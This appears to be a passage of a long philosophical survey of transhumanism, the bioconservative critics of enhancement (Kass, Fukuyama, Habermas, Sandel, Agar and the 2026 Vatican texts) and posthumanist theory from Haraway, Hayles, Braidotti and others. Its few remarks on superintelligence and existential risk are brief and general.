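Some critics think what is good for a being depends on its kind. A clover would gain nothing by becoming a rhododendron, since each plant thrives in its own way. Bostrom answers that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about. If you need sleep, you have a reason to sleep tonight, but that doesn't give you a reason to remain a creature that needs sleep. He allows exceptions. If Mr Bloggs is devoted to Mrs Bloggs above everything, and she wants him to stay human, becoming posthuman might be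 bad for him.

### The reversal test

Many people accept that greater intelligence might be good for an individual but expect it to be bad for society. They fear that cleverer people would be more easily bored, more competitive or better at inventing weapons. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much of this pessimism comes from status quo bias, a mistaken preference for the way things are now. They cite a study in which two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with the better supply kept what they had, as did 58 per cent of those with the worse one. Only about 6 per cent of each group chose what the other group had.

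Under their test, anyone who opposes a change must also consider the opposite change. Someone who opposes raising human intelligence, for example, must say whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they must believe the present level is better than any level close to it. Few levels are better than all those near them, so they need to explain why the present one is.

There is sometimes a good reason to keep a human trait as it is. If everyone grew four inches taller, clothes, cars and buildings would no longer fit, and nobody would gain much. Evolution may also have optimized a trait, such as the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this applies to intelligence, because conditions have changed. A larger brain needs more energy, but food is now plentiful, and Caesarean sections have eased the limit that the birth canal set on the size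 of a baby's head.

The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the test. It worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether people already lived too long. It said it would not favour shorter lives, but also that the present average was not ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it dropped the subject there. The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass a version of the test, because he objects to parents controlling their children's traits and seems to think parents should have less influence than they do now.

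A second version deals with objections about risk and the drawbacks of change. Suppose that average intelligence is 100 on some scale. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water and lowers average intelligence by 10 points, and a safe gene therapy permanently raises it by 10.

| Situation | Effect of poison | Effect of therapy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0 | 0 | 100 |
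| Poison, no therapy | −10 | 0 | 90 |
| Poison and therapy | −10 | +10 | 100 |
| Poison disappears years later | 0 | +10 | 110 |

Nearly everyone would approve of the therapy while the poison was in the water. Once the poison disappears, the average rises to 110, and the only way to keep it at 100 is to damage people's brains again, for instance by putting poison back in the water. Hardly anyone would want that. But the therapy would have produced the same average of 110 without any accident. People who accept that average after the poison disappears therefore need a special reason to reject it when there has been no accident.

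The main objection is that preferring what exists is not always a bias. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things because they exist, even if we could replace them with somewhat better ones. Loving parents would not exchange their child for a more talented one. Someone who values humanity in this way can oppose both raising and lowering human capacities without believing that the present level is the best one.

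The poison case weakens this objection where the change is small, since few people are so attached to an average of 100 that they would poison the water to keep it. People are more likely to be attached to a whole human way of life, which only a large change would threaten. Bostrom and Ord concede that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak, and becoming posthuman is by definition a very large change. They suggest imagining repeated rounds of poisoning and therapy and asking at which round people ought to stop. That is a fair challenge, but a series of steps that each seem harmless can still lead to a result nobody would have chosen. The test therefore supports modest enhancement much better than it supports Bostrom's larger hope.

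### What the branches want from the state and from AI

According to Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), transhumanists generally hold that enhancements should be widely available, that adults should have broad discretion over which to use, and that parents should normally have the right to choose them for their children. The branches of the movement disagree about who should make this happen.

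Extropians take their name from extropy, which *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines as a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". They want the state to uphold the rule of law and otherwise leave people free to experiment, trade and cooperate. AI is one of many tools that individuals might use to transform themselves. According to More, this broadly libertarian outlook was common among transhumanists, and perhaps the majority view, from the late 1980s through the 1990s.

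Democratic transhumanists, whose leading writer is the sociologist James Hughes, want the state to do much more. Hughes's *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) describes twentieth-century politics as a contest along economic and cultural lines, and he is progressive on both. A hostile blog post, Amor Mundi's *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), quotes his view that machines can free people from work only if people act collectively to ensure it. He supports a guaranteed basic income for that reason. Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*, a libertarian review of his ideas, objects that transhumanism does not need old-fashioned social democracy.

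*What is Transhumanism?*, the movement's list of frequently asked questions, suggests as a compromise that a society that finds its inequalities unacceptable can use progressive taxes and pay for genetic enhancements through social security instead of banning them. The list also separates enhancements that are good in themselves, such as health, from those that mainly help one person beat another, such as height. Everybody gains if everybody becomes healthier, but the advantages of height cancel out if everybody becomes taller, so enhancements of the second kind deserve less encouragement.

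Singularitarians prioritize AI. On January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed to reach the Singularity through open-source AI, with a target date of 2010. The plan relied on programmers and a new AI industry rather than government. If smarter-than-human intelligence will shape everything that follows, its values matter more than any tax or health policy, so singularitarians stress that it must be ethical.

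Some transhumanists would even let a superintelligent machine govern. Hughes criticised this hope in *Problems of Transhumanism*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, but noted that most transhumanists firmly support individual rights and prefer democracy to the alternatives. According to More, some on the democratic side might accept a world government run by a superintelligence, and some libertarians imagine such a machine as a guide or local governor.

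### Transhumanism without a singularity

Max More argues that transhumanists share goals but no schedule. He calls it a misconception that transhumanism is a prediction, an idea many people have taken from Kurzweil's forecasts. Transhumanists need only expect in general terms that technology will keep advancing, and steady progress would be enough.

US life expectancy rose by about thirty years in the twentieth century, or three years a decade. If healthy life lengthened at that pace, a typical healthspan of 70 years would reach 170 in a little over three centuries. People would then be posthuman in Bostrom's sense, although no generation would have experienced a sudden change. Most of the past gain came from preventing early deaths, and the maximum lifespan hardly changed, so medicine would have to slow ageing itself to make healthspans this long, though it could do so gradually.

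A singularity could also leave people unenhanced, since an intelligence explosion in software would not by itself alter anyone's body or brain. The machines might kill everyone, or they might make everyone rich while governments ban enhancement or most people decline it.

Expecting radical technology is not a reason to welcome it, either. In a 2000 article for *Wired*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took forecasts of advanced robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology very seriously and concluded that people should give up the research.

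*What is Transhumanism?* says that nobody can become posthuman at present, and advises those who want to do so to live healthily, save money and sign up for cryonics. Three centuries of steady progress would not help them personally. A superintelligence that quickly solved the remaining problems might, which helps explain why so many transhumanists hope for a singularity even though their philosophy does not require one.

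### Warnings of catastrophe

Transhumanists also warned early that the same technologies could destroy us. In the Declaration, Baily and colleagues write that "not all change is progress" and that some realistic scenarios lead to the loss of everything we value. They call for heavy funding to reduce existential risks, events that would wipe out intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential.

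*What is Transhumanism?* considers it "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of such a disaster before we have the opportunity to become posthuman at less than 20 per cent, though it describes this estimate as partly subjective. The possible causes it lists include engineered diseases, nuclear war and tiny self-replicating machines deliberately designed to be destructive. A superintelligence could cause extinction if it were merely indifferent to human welfare. If it obeyed only its programmers or the company that commissioned it, humanity might survive but lose most of its future.

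Some transhumanists reject Joy's ban as unrealistic and fear that it would weaken those who complied. They prefer "differential technological development", slowing harmful technologies while speeding up protective ones. Bostrom and Ord add that refusing to enhance intelligence also carries risks, since cleverer people might foresee and prevent disasters that we would miss.

These warnings are hard to reconcile with a small state. Everyone benefits when the risk of extinction falls, whether or not they helped reduce it, so individuals have too little reason to pay for the work. Personal choice is a plausible rule for taking a drug that slows ageing, but not for building a machine that could kill everyone.

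More wrote that even the transhumanists most concerned about risk still favoured strong but cautious progress, because they believed that trying to block it would only increase the danger. Yudkowsky, one of the first singularitarians, no longer fits that description. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky still supports research into making people more intelligent.

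## The case for keeping human nature and its limits

Bioconservatives want to protect human nature or its limits from radical enhancement, and they object even to enhancements that work as intended. Most of the dangers that transhumanists warn about, by contrast, come from accidents, weapons or badly designed machines. Bostrom divides bioconservatives' worries into the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade the person who does it and the fear that posthumans would threaten everyone else. Some of these critics are religious, but most of their arguments do not depend on God, and none of the critics discussed here opposes ordinary medicine.

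### Nature as a guide

Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argues that each species has its own given nature and that people owe special respect to theirs. Turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and Kass thinks trying to turn him into more than a man might too.

Bostrom replies that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and that human nature includes tendencies to murder, torture and racism. If we are right to refuse those gifts, we can't justify keeping the others just because they are natural. Kass could answer that he means only the best parts of our nature. But then he needs another standard for choosing them, and anyone could use that standard to judge enhancements one at a time.

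Kass also predicts that technical mastery of human nature will end in mediocrity and drugged contentment, as in *Brave New World*, by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous. Bostrom points out that the people in the novel are not posthuman, since they have ordinary bodies and lifespans, and their rulers have deliberately stunted the minds of most of them. He concludes that the best protection is to defend individual choice against any would-be world controller.

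That reply works better against the novel than against Kass, because free people might choose contentment over striving by taking prescribed drugs, without a ruler imposing it. Bostrom would respond to bad choices with education and persuasion instead of a ban, as liberal societies usually do, though these might not work.

### Fukuyama's Factor X

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is more concerned with equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he asks what entitles people to equal rights when they differ so much in strength, talent and character. If we ignore everything accidental about a person, such as skin colour, looks and social class, he thinks an essential human quality remains that deserves respect. He calls it Factor X. He does not identify it with reason, language, emotion or consciousness alone, but with all of these together in a whole human being. His argument runs roughly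 as follows:

1. Equal rights rest on a quality that all human beings share.
2. That quality depends on the genetic inheritance typical of our species.
3. Radical enhancement would change this inheritance in some people and not in others.
4. People would then no longer share the quality, and equal rights would lose their basis.

When the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked several writers in 2004 to name the world's most dangerous idea, Fukuyama chose transhumanism and suggested that equality might be its first victim. Bostrom replied that the only real danger was that people on both left and right might find transhumanism more attractive than Fukuyama's bioconservatism.

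Bostrom's longer reply separates two meanings of dignity: moral status, which is the right to a basic level of respect, and excellence or worthiness, which people already have to very different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have both. He thinks Fukuyama treats moral concern as fixed in amount, so that including new members must push others out. But Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and Bostrom sees no reason why including posthumans should exclude anyone else.

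This history is weaker evidence than it looks. The excluded groups were never inferior in the ways their oppressors alleged, but posthumans really would be more capable than everyone else, and unenhanced people would have to hope that posthumans kept respecting them. Bostrom has a better precedent in modern societies, which already protect people with very unequal abilities, including those with severe mental disabilities.

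In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan explains how beings with very different abilities could still be moral equals. On his view, the threshold for full moral status is the ability to reason about how one ought to act, and beings who reason better do not have a higher status. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in a 2013 article, however, that since people have a higher status than mice, there may well be a status higher than ours. Beings who had it, he argued, might be justified in sacrificing us for important ends, as medical researchers now sacrifice mice.

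Factor X does not help Fukuyama decide between these views. If it is a combination of human capacities, a posthuman who kept them all and added more would still have it. If it is a typical human genome, it is hard to see why it should matter morally. Fukuyama's prediction could still come true, because enhanced people might refuse to treat others as equals even without a good reason.

The lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi expected posthumans to see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary people to consider striking first. They therefore proposed treating human cloning and all inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity. Bostrom doubts that people would split into two camps, since they would probably differ by degree. He adds that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already gang up on the shortest 10 per cent but do not.

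But Bostrom accepts that the comparison would fail if a single being or a small group became powerful enough to take over the planet, because laws and police could not restrain it. He says that anyone who wanted to create such a being, for example a superintelligent machine, would first have to ensure that it had humane inclinations.

Fukuyama's second argument does not depend on Factor X. He thinks our good traits are connected to our bad ones, so that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and people without aggression could not defend themselves. An enhancement that removed a fault might therefore remove a virtue too. This is a good reason to test changes to personality slowly and to keep them reversible. The argument is weaker against a treatment that slows ageing, because nobody has identified a virtue that such a treatment would put at risk.

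### Habermas and the designed child

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries about parents designing their children rather than adults enhancing themselves. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he imagines a young person who learns that her parents chose some of her genes to give her a particular talent. She may then be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, because someone else's intentions are part of what she had taken to be her own nature. The relationship is also one-sided, since she can never choose her parents' genes.

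Habermas argues that parents should not choose their children's genes, even though they also shape them by upbringing, because a teenager can challenge and reject her upbringing but not her genome. He makes an exception for preventing very serious disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would have agreed.

Bostrom replies that a girl whose parents selected her genes has as much choice over her life as a girl who got the same genes by chance, and that better health and abilities might give her more choice. Genes that parents do not select are left to chance, and he remarks that a real parent with Mother Nature's record would be in jail for child abuse and murder. The philosopher Hans Jonas feared that selecting children's genes would leave future people in bondage to the dead. Bostrom thinks this is almost certainly wrong, because our descendants will have better technology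 and could undo any change they disliked.

These replies show that a designed child need not have fewer options, but Habermas objects to the relationship between the child and the parent who designed her. Suppose one girl is very tall by luck and another is equally tall because her father wanted a basketball player. Their options are the same, but only the second has to deal with her father's plan. Habermas's argument is strong in cases like hers and much weaker when parents choose something useful in almost any life, such as a good memory. It also depends on how designed children would feel, and Habermas says only that "we cannot rule out" the harm.

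### Sandel on life as a gift

In "The Case Against Perfection", a 2004 essay that he expanded into a book in 2007, Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement, a drive to master everything about ourselves. He argues that this drive makes it harder to appreciate that our talents and our children are gifts that are not wholly our own doing. He does not think Habermas has found the real fault, because children do not choose their traits with or without enhancement, and an objection about children could not explain why many people are uneasy about athletes who enhance themselves.

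He also expects practical damage. As people gain control over their traits, others will hold them responsible for more. A basketball coach can now blame a player for standing in the wrong place, and one day might blame the player for being too short.

Sandel argues that solidarity would weaken too, since people share risks partly because they don't know who will be unlucky. Suppose ten people each have a one-in-ten chance of needing treatment that costs $100,000. Insurance costs each of them about $10,000, and all ten have a reason to buy it. If a genetic test shows which one will fall ill, the other nine no longer have a selfish reason to pay. Sandel thinks successful people who saw their talents as their own achievement would likewise have less reason to share their rewards with those who have less.

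The insurance example supports him less than it seems to, because the test, not enhancement, causes the damage. Enhancement might even reduce the damage if it lowered the tenth person's risk. Governments can also require everyone to join the pool, though voters may not support this for long if they stop believing that luck made them what they are.

In "Is There a Problem with Enhancement?" (2005), the philosopher Frances Kamm objected that a parent can want a healthier or cleverer child without wanting mastery for its own sake. She also pointed out that people don't honour everything in nature, such as cancer cells and tornadoes. Sandel accepts medicine because it restores natural human functions, but, like Kass, he then has to explain why the natural level of a function is the right one.

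Sandel says his argument does not depend on religion, because people can call an athlete's talent a gift without deciding who gave it. But if nobody gave it, "gift" means only that the talent is unearned. Knowing that we did not earn our talents is a good reason for modesty, but not clearly a reason to leave them as they are.

### Agar and the value of human experiences

Agar's *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) defended parents' freedom to enhance their children, and he still accepts moderate enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he rejects radical enhancement, which raises important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He argues that some experiences and ways of living are valuable to members of one species but not another. Radically enhanced people would probably stop caring about much that now makes their lives worth living, including their relationships with those who stayed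 behind.

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar thinks we value many abilities for the experiences they bring as well as for their results. We can admire a great marathon runner partly because we can imagine the effort from the inside, which we can't do for a being that covers the distance in a few minutes. The faster run is a better result but not necessarily a more valuable experience for creatures like us.

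The posthuman might say afterwards that the change had been wonderful. Agar compares this to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a film in which aliens replace the people of a town with contented duplicates. The duplicates' satisfaction gives the townspeople no reason to submit. Agar's argument is better than Kass's because it appeals to what people care about rather than to nature. It also explains why much more of an ability could be worse for us even if slightly more would be better, which is the kind of answer Bostrom and Ord's reversal test requires.

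Bostrom's comparison with growing up only partly answers Agar's worry. Children also stop caring about things they once loved, but they are joining a community of adults who already love them, whereas the first posthumans would be leaving their own community.

Agar's conclusion also depends on the person. A mathematician who would give up almost anything to understand a deep theorem has a reason, based on human values she already holds, to accept radical cognitive enhancement. His argument gives many people a strong reason to refuse radical enhancement, but it is weak support for forbidding it to everyone.

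### Limits in the Vatican documents of 2026

The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, published in March 2026, starts from the fact that human beings know they are finite and long for the infinite. The Commission, a body of theologians whose work the Pope approved for publication, describes four possible responses. People can treat the finite as absolute, flee into a fictitious infinity, try to come to terms with their limits, or live with the tension and hope for a fulfilment received as a gift. The Commission favours the last. It calls the transhumanist hope of immortality in this world naive and arrogant, and posthumanism a form of escapism.

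A transhumanist who wants to be healthy at 170 could accept much of this, because such a life would still be finite. The Commission also says people must not simply resign themselves to every limit, so its argument counts more against hoping for salvation from technology than against any particular treatment.

Leo XIV (2026) makes a broader case for limits in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching) whose third chapter has a section on transhumanism and posthumanism. He argues that people often flourish through their limitations. Illness, loss and failure can teach compassion and bring others close. He also thinks that eliminating suffering entirely would extinguish love and desire, much as Fukuyama thinks that love depends on jealousy.

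A non-believer can accept that suffering sometimes teaches compassion. But people who have learned compassion through illness usually still want a cure, and Leo agrees that relieving suffering is right. Posthumans in Bostrom's sense could still fail, grieve and disappoint one another. Leo's argument therefore applies to the removal of all limits, which he says "would no longer be human". Many transhumanists would accept that description but not see it as an objection.

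His warning about vulnerable people is more worrying. If we see the human being as something to perfect or surpass, he writes, it becomes easier to think some lives less useful or less worthy, and then to justify "necessary sacrifices" for the good of the species. Wanting to cure a condition does not imply contempt for people who have it, and a doctor can treat paralysis without looking down on paralysed patients. But people wrongly moved from one to the other on a large scale in the coercive eugenics programmes of the twentieth century. Bostrom cites the same programmes as a reason to keep governments out of such decisions. The two remedies differ, but a society could both protect individual choice and value the weak.

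The Vatican texts also warn of a divided humanity. The International Theological Commission writes that dreams of self-creation rest on the idea of an isolated individual, while the market and the pursuit of profit determine what happens to real people. This damages common bonds and leaves people with few opportunities less free.

Leo returned to this theme in an address on 13 November 2026 at a Catholic university in Chiclayo, Peru, where he had once been grand chancellor. In the Vatican's text, *Apostolic Journey to Peru* (2026), he says technology is not always neutral, because it can carry the interests and ambitions of those who design and control it, and he warns against a "technocratic paradigm" that treats efficiency as the supreme value. Human Events' *Pope Leo slams trans, posthumanist ideology, urges followers to embrace life* quotes his remark that science must not become "a privilege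 reserved for millionaires seeking immortality" while whole peoples live in poverty. According to Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo XIV Takes On Silicon Valley’s Immortality Dream in Chiclayo*, he added that the myth of self-sufficiency "leads us to discard the weak".

This argument does not depend on a religious premise, and many transhumanists share the concern. It is an objection to unequal distribution, so it would be much weaker if the treatments became as cheap as vaccines. Until then, the money spent on extending the lives of people who already live longest could instead save many people who would otherwise die young.

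### The arguments that depend on faith

Some of the Vatican's arguments depend on belief in God, and they fill gaps in the secular ones. Sandel described life as a gift but could not say who gives it. For the International Theological Commission, being a person is a free gift from God that also becomes a task, and each of us shapes an identity "starting from the body given". The Commission therefore distrusts the idea of knowledge without a body or ties to other people, and it thinks transhumanist dreams rest on that idea. This criticism applies much better to mind uploading than to a longer healthy life, which would keep the body.

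Fukuyama also could not say what Factor X was. Leo grounds the deepest kind of human dignity in the belief that God wills, creates and loves every human being, whatever that person can do. If this is true, differences in ability cannot make people unequal in worth, and the danger is that people will stop recognising their equality. This belief is a firmer basis for dignity than a set of capacities, but only for those who share it.

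The religious argument also offers a rival way to exceed human limits. The Commission accepts that the desire to go beyond oneself is part of human nature, and it finds the right form of that desire in Dante's verb *trasumanar*, where the history of "transhumanism" begins. In Dante's sense, people surpass themselves through union with God. Leo XIV cites Thomas Aquinas's teaching that such a transformation surpasses every capability of created nature, so no technology could produce it.

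At the encyclical's presentation, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine office, said that transhumanists replace faith in God with faith in technology, and Christian hope with a superficial hope for new products, while forgetting love (The Catholic Herald, 2026).

Leo had also rejected technological immortality in December 2025. Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV criticizes transhumanism* (2025) quotes him as saying that Christ's resurrection "reveals to us that death is not opposed to life". People who expect to rise from the dead have less reason to fear dying at 85, but this argument gives those who don't share that belief no reason to refuse another century of health.

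Even for a believer, these premises do not rule out enhancement. If grace does something that no technology can do, a drug that slows ageing does not compete with it. Leo welcomes technology that relieves suffering and "unlocks new possibilities", as long as people keep their capacity for relationship and love, and many enhancements could meet that condition.

### A Christian transhumanist answer

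Christian transhumanists, who see technology as one means of serving God's purposes, use this opening. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist newsletter's reflection on the encyclical, accepts most of Leo's aims. It shares his fear that AI development is becoming reckless and his wish to judge technology by what it does for "the least among us". It also agrees that extreme forms of transhumanism can dehumanise people, but asks for good-faith discussion of each idea rather than a verdict on the whole movement.

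The disagreement is about Christian humanism, the tradition Leo relies on. The essay describes it as a Renaissance philosophy that may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age. It proposes that Christian transhumanism can supply them by taking what is sound from both Christian humanism and secular transhumanism. It does not say what the missing tools are or address Leo's claim that people mature through their limits, which a transhumanist most needs to answer.

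A commenter on the essay asked why it speaks of "truly becoming more than human" instead of "more fully human", as if God's creation of humans had not been enough. The same question applies to Leo, who quotes Pope Francis's statement that we become fully human when we become more than human. Both sides say that people become more than human through love and with God's help. They disagree about whether technology can contribute, and a Christian transhumanist would have to show how a longer life or a sharper mind brings anyone closer to God.

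## The posthumanist case against the humanist subject

Transhumanists and bioconservatives disagree about whether to change human beings, but both usually assume that they know what a human being is. Posthumanists dispute the standard answer, that a human being is a self-contained, rational individual who owns his own body and abilities. They argue that nobody has ever fit this description, and that people have used it to rank much of humanity, and all animals, as less than human.

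### The self-owning individual

In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) takes her account of this individual from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who called the view possessive individualism. In this view, a person owns his own capacities, "owing nothing to society for them", and freedom means independence from the wills of others. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke imagined such people in a state of nature, before markets existed, so that a worker who sold his labour would be selling something he already owned. Macpherson objected that only people who already lived in a market society would think of themselves as property, and that the supposedly natural individual is therefore a product of that society.

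The origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is right. A liberal can also treat self-ownership as a moral rule that nobody else may own you, without making any claim about history. But self-ownership is false as a description of people, since everyone spends years in the care of others and learns to speak from them.

The posthumanists' more serious charge is that humanism ranks people. The philosopher Rosi Braidotti begins the first chapter of *The Posthuman* (2013) with Leonardo da Vinci's *Vitruvian Man*, the drawing of a well-proportioned man inside a circle and a square. If one kind of person is the measure of humanity, anyone who differs from him seems to fall short. Braidotti argues that Europeans treated difference as inferiority, and so reduced women, colonised peoples and others to "disposable bodies". In *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*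 (2013), the philosopher Ferrando gives the example of chattel slavery, in which owners bought and sold people as property. She connects it to the Great Chain of Being, an old ranking of everything that exists. The ranking put humans above animals and also encouraged people to rank one another.

Animals fare worst under the humanist model, because even generous versions of it exclude them. Braidotti describes how farmers in Britain and elsewhere in Europe caused "mad cow disease" by feeding cows meat-based fodder. She also cites newspaper figures from 2003 that put the subsidy for a Japanese cow at $2,555, about 21 times the national income per person in Ethiopia. The comparison is easy to misread, because the money went to farmers and did not benefit the cow. It better supports her claim that the global economy values living things, including people, by what they earn.

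### Haraway's cyborg

Donna Haraway, a biologist and feminist theorist, published the first version of her essay on cyborgs in 1985. The best-known text is *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 1991). A cyborg is a hybrid of organism and machine, and Haraway uses it as what she calls an "ironic political myth", a figure for people who don't fit the old categories. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

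1. Western thought relies on pairs such as mind and body, culture and nature, male and female, civilised and primitive.
2. People have used these pairs to justify dominating whoever falls on the lower side, including women, people of colour, workers and animals.
3. Science and technology have blurred the boundaries that keep the pairs apart.
4. Oppressed groups should therefore stop claiming a pure or natural identity, and form alliances across the boundaries.

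Haraway describes three blurred boundaries. The first is between humans and animals, since biologists have found no trait, whether language, tool use or social behaviour, that convincingly separates them. The second is between organisms and machines, because machines have become so active that she calls them "disturbingly lively" and us "frighteningly inert". The third, between the physical and the non-physical, weakens as machines shrink to invisible circuits and signals.

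Haraway's fourth step was to criticize fellow feminists. Some opposed technology in the name of nature and the female body, and she thought they were accepting the opposition between nature and technology that had been used against them. Her essay ends with the words "I would rather be a cyborg than a goddess." She preferred alliances based on affinity, which people choose, to those based on identity, which they supposedly have by nature. Her example was the Livermore Action Group, an anti-nuclear protest group in California that included witches, engineers, Christians and Leninists.

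Haraway acknowledges that cyborgs came from "militarism and patriarchal capitalism". The United States budgeted $84 billion in 1984 for military command, control, communications and intelligence, and women in Asia assembled the chips. She therefore says that a cyborg world could mean either total control of the planet or a life without fear of our kinship with animals and machines.

This concession matters because the second and third steps do not show that domination will weaken as the boundaries blur. A slaveholder could know that his slaves were human and still keep them. Blurring a boundary removes one excuse for cruelty, but people who profit from cruelty can look for another.

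### How information lost its body

Hayles's book began with her horror at a passage by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He imagined a robot surgeon that reads a brain layer by layer, destroying it in the process, and transfers the mind to a computer, where the patient wakes up unchanged. Hayles wanted to know how intelligent people had come to find this plausible, and she found the answer in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

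Her answer begins with the definition of information in the theory that Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener formalised in the 1940s. In that theory, the information in a message depends only on how probable the message was. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so choosing one of eight equally likely messages conveys three bits. The figure is the same for ink, radio or smoke signals, and it doesn't depend on what the messages mean. This was very useful for designing telephone systems.

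At the Macy conferences of the 1940s and early 1950s, Shannon, Wiener, von Neumann and others extended the idea to living things. Warren McCulloch modeled neurons as information processors. If a brain processes information, and information is the same in any medium, then the brain's material begins to look incidental. Wiener proposed in the 1950s that one could in theory telegraph a human being. Hayles objects that the definition of information served a specific purpose and that people applied it to consciousness without justification.

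She divides what followed into three waves. From 1945 to 1960, researchers concentrated on homeostasis, the way a system keeps itself stable through feedback, as sweating keeps the body's temperature steady. From about 1960 to 1980 they studied reflexivity, which brings the observer into the system being observed. After 1980, researchers in artificial life wrote programs that evolved by themselves, and some claimed that the programs were alive because they had the informational form of life.

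Wiener wanted to protect the self-governing individual, but feedback made that difficult. When information loops through a person, a tool and the surroundings, it is hard to say where the person ends. Hayles welcomes this blurring of boundaries but regrets that cybernetics kept the worst feature of the liberal model, which treated the body as something a person has rather than something a person is. Philosophers could call the liberal individual universal only by ignoring sex, race and other bodily differences. Moravec's idea of uploading the mind takes this neglect of the body further.

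Hayles finds it in the Turing test as well. In Turing's 1950 paper, the judge sees only typed words, and in one version has to tell a man from a woman instead of a human from a machine. Hiding the bodies from the start builds in the assumption that intelligence is a matter of handling symbols.

Hayles's history explains why uploading came to seem natural, but a belief with a dubious history can still be true. Someone who thinks that minds depend on how a brain is organised need not rely on Shannon's definition. The history is more effective against people who treat the belief as obvious. Hayles hoped for a posthuman who uses information technology but accepts being mortal and dependent on the material world. In *My Mother Was a Computer* (2005), she acknowledged that computing had spread so far that her contrast between the liberal subject and the posthuman had begun to fade into history.

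### Wolfe on transhumanism as more humanism

Cary Wolfe, a professor of English at Rice University, thinks transhumanists are still humanists. Jansen and colleagues quote him as saying that transhumanism "should be seen as an intensification of humanism". In an essay introducing his book *What Is Posthumanism?* (Wolfe, 2010), he argues that transhumanists such as Kurzweil keep the humanist ideals of rationality, autonomy and human perfectibility. They also keep the dream of rising above the body and our animal origins, and hope to achieve it through engineering.

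Transhumanists wouldn't deny most of this, since More himself stresses their debt to the Enlightenment. Wolfe therefore has to show that the humanism they intensify is itself flawed. He argues that humanists are inconsistent because they reject dogma and parochial moral solutions but keep the dogma that *Homo sapiens* differs in kind from every other form of life.

Wolfe uses language as a test case, since humanists often treat it as what sets humans apart. He sees it as a tool that comes to each of us from outside and belongs to a wider range of animal communication. He borrows an example from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, in which a girl who hears "I love you" will probably pay more attention to the tone and gestures than to the words.

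Wolfe also argues that someone can attack human privilege in a thoroughly humanist way. For example, a philosopher who demands rights for chimpanzees because they reason and plan somewhat as we do still makes rights depend on thinking like a human. Wolfe makes the same criticism of some writing on disability, and would rather value different ways of living because they are different.

This is a good criticism of testing animals for capacities they share with us, but it doesn't offer a good alternative. A malaria parasite also has a unique way of living, and nobody feels obliged to protect it for that reason. To explain why cruelty to a pig is worse than cruelty to a parasite, we have to appeal to something like the ability to suffer, which is again a capacity pigs share with us.

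### Braidotti's affirmative subject

Braidotti wants to do more than criticise, and she starts from what she calls the nature–culture continuum, the view that no sharp line separates what is natural from what people construct. Earlier feminists relied on such a line. When Simone de Beauvoir wrote that one is not born but becomes a woman, she meant that society had made women's position and could therefore change it. Braidotti admires what they achieved with this distinction but thinks genetics and other sciences have made it untenable.

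In *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition*, the sociologist Susen (2022) traces Braidotti's alternative to the humanist subject back to the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who held that there is only one kind of matter. Braidotti holds that all living matter organises itself, so self-organisation does not set humans apart. In *Posthuman Critical Theory*, she defines the subject as "transversal, relational, affective, embedded and embodied". On this view, a self takes shape through its relations with other people, animals and machines, feels as well as reasons, and always has a body and a location. Her ethical motto is that we are all in this together, and she asks people to build relations that let many forms of life flourish.

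Braidotti does not assume that blurred boundaries are good in themselves. Biotechnology companies already ignore the line between humans and other species when they treat genetic code as capital. War has changed in a similar way. In 2011 an American drone, flown from Sicily and controlled from a base outside Las Vegas, helped bomb the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi's convoy. Braidotti asks whether we can still call the drone's operator a pilot.

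Braidotti's argument is weak where it moves from biology to ethics. A tumour is living matter that organises itself, and we don't owe it respect. Her picture of the self as dependent on others is convincing without the theory of matter, and her ethics would be easier to defend if it rested on that dependence alone.

### Ferrando's three parts

Ferrando gives the most compact statement of what these writers have in common. In a talk at New York University, Ferrando divided posthumanism into three parts:

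| Part | What it claims | What it opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Post-humanism | The human is not one but many | Taking one kind of person as the model for all |
| Post-anthropocentrism | Humans are not the most important species | Ranking all other life below us |
| Post-dualism | Things exist through their connections | Dividing the world into opposed pairs, such as mind and body |

People can accept one part of this case without the others. A human-rights lawyer who eats meat might accept the first and reject the second. An animal-rights campaigner who believes in immaterial souls could accept the second but still separate mind from body. Haraway's essay covers all three parts, while Hayles's history is mainly about the third.

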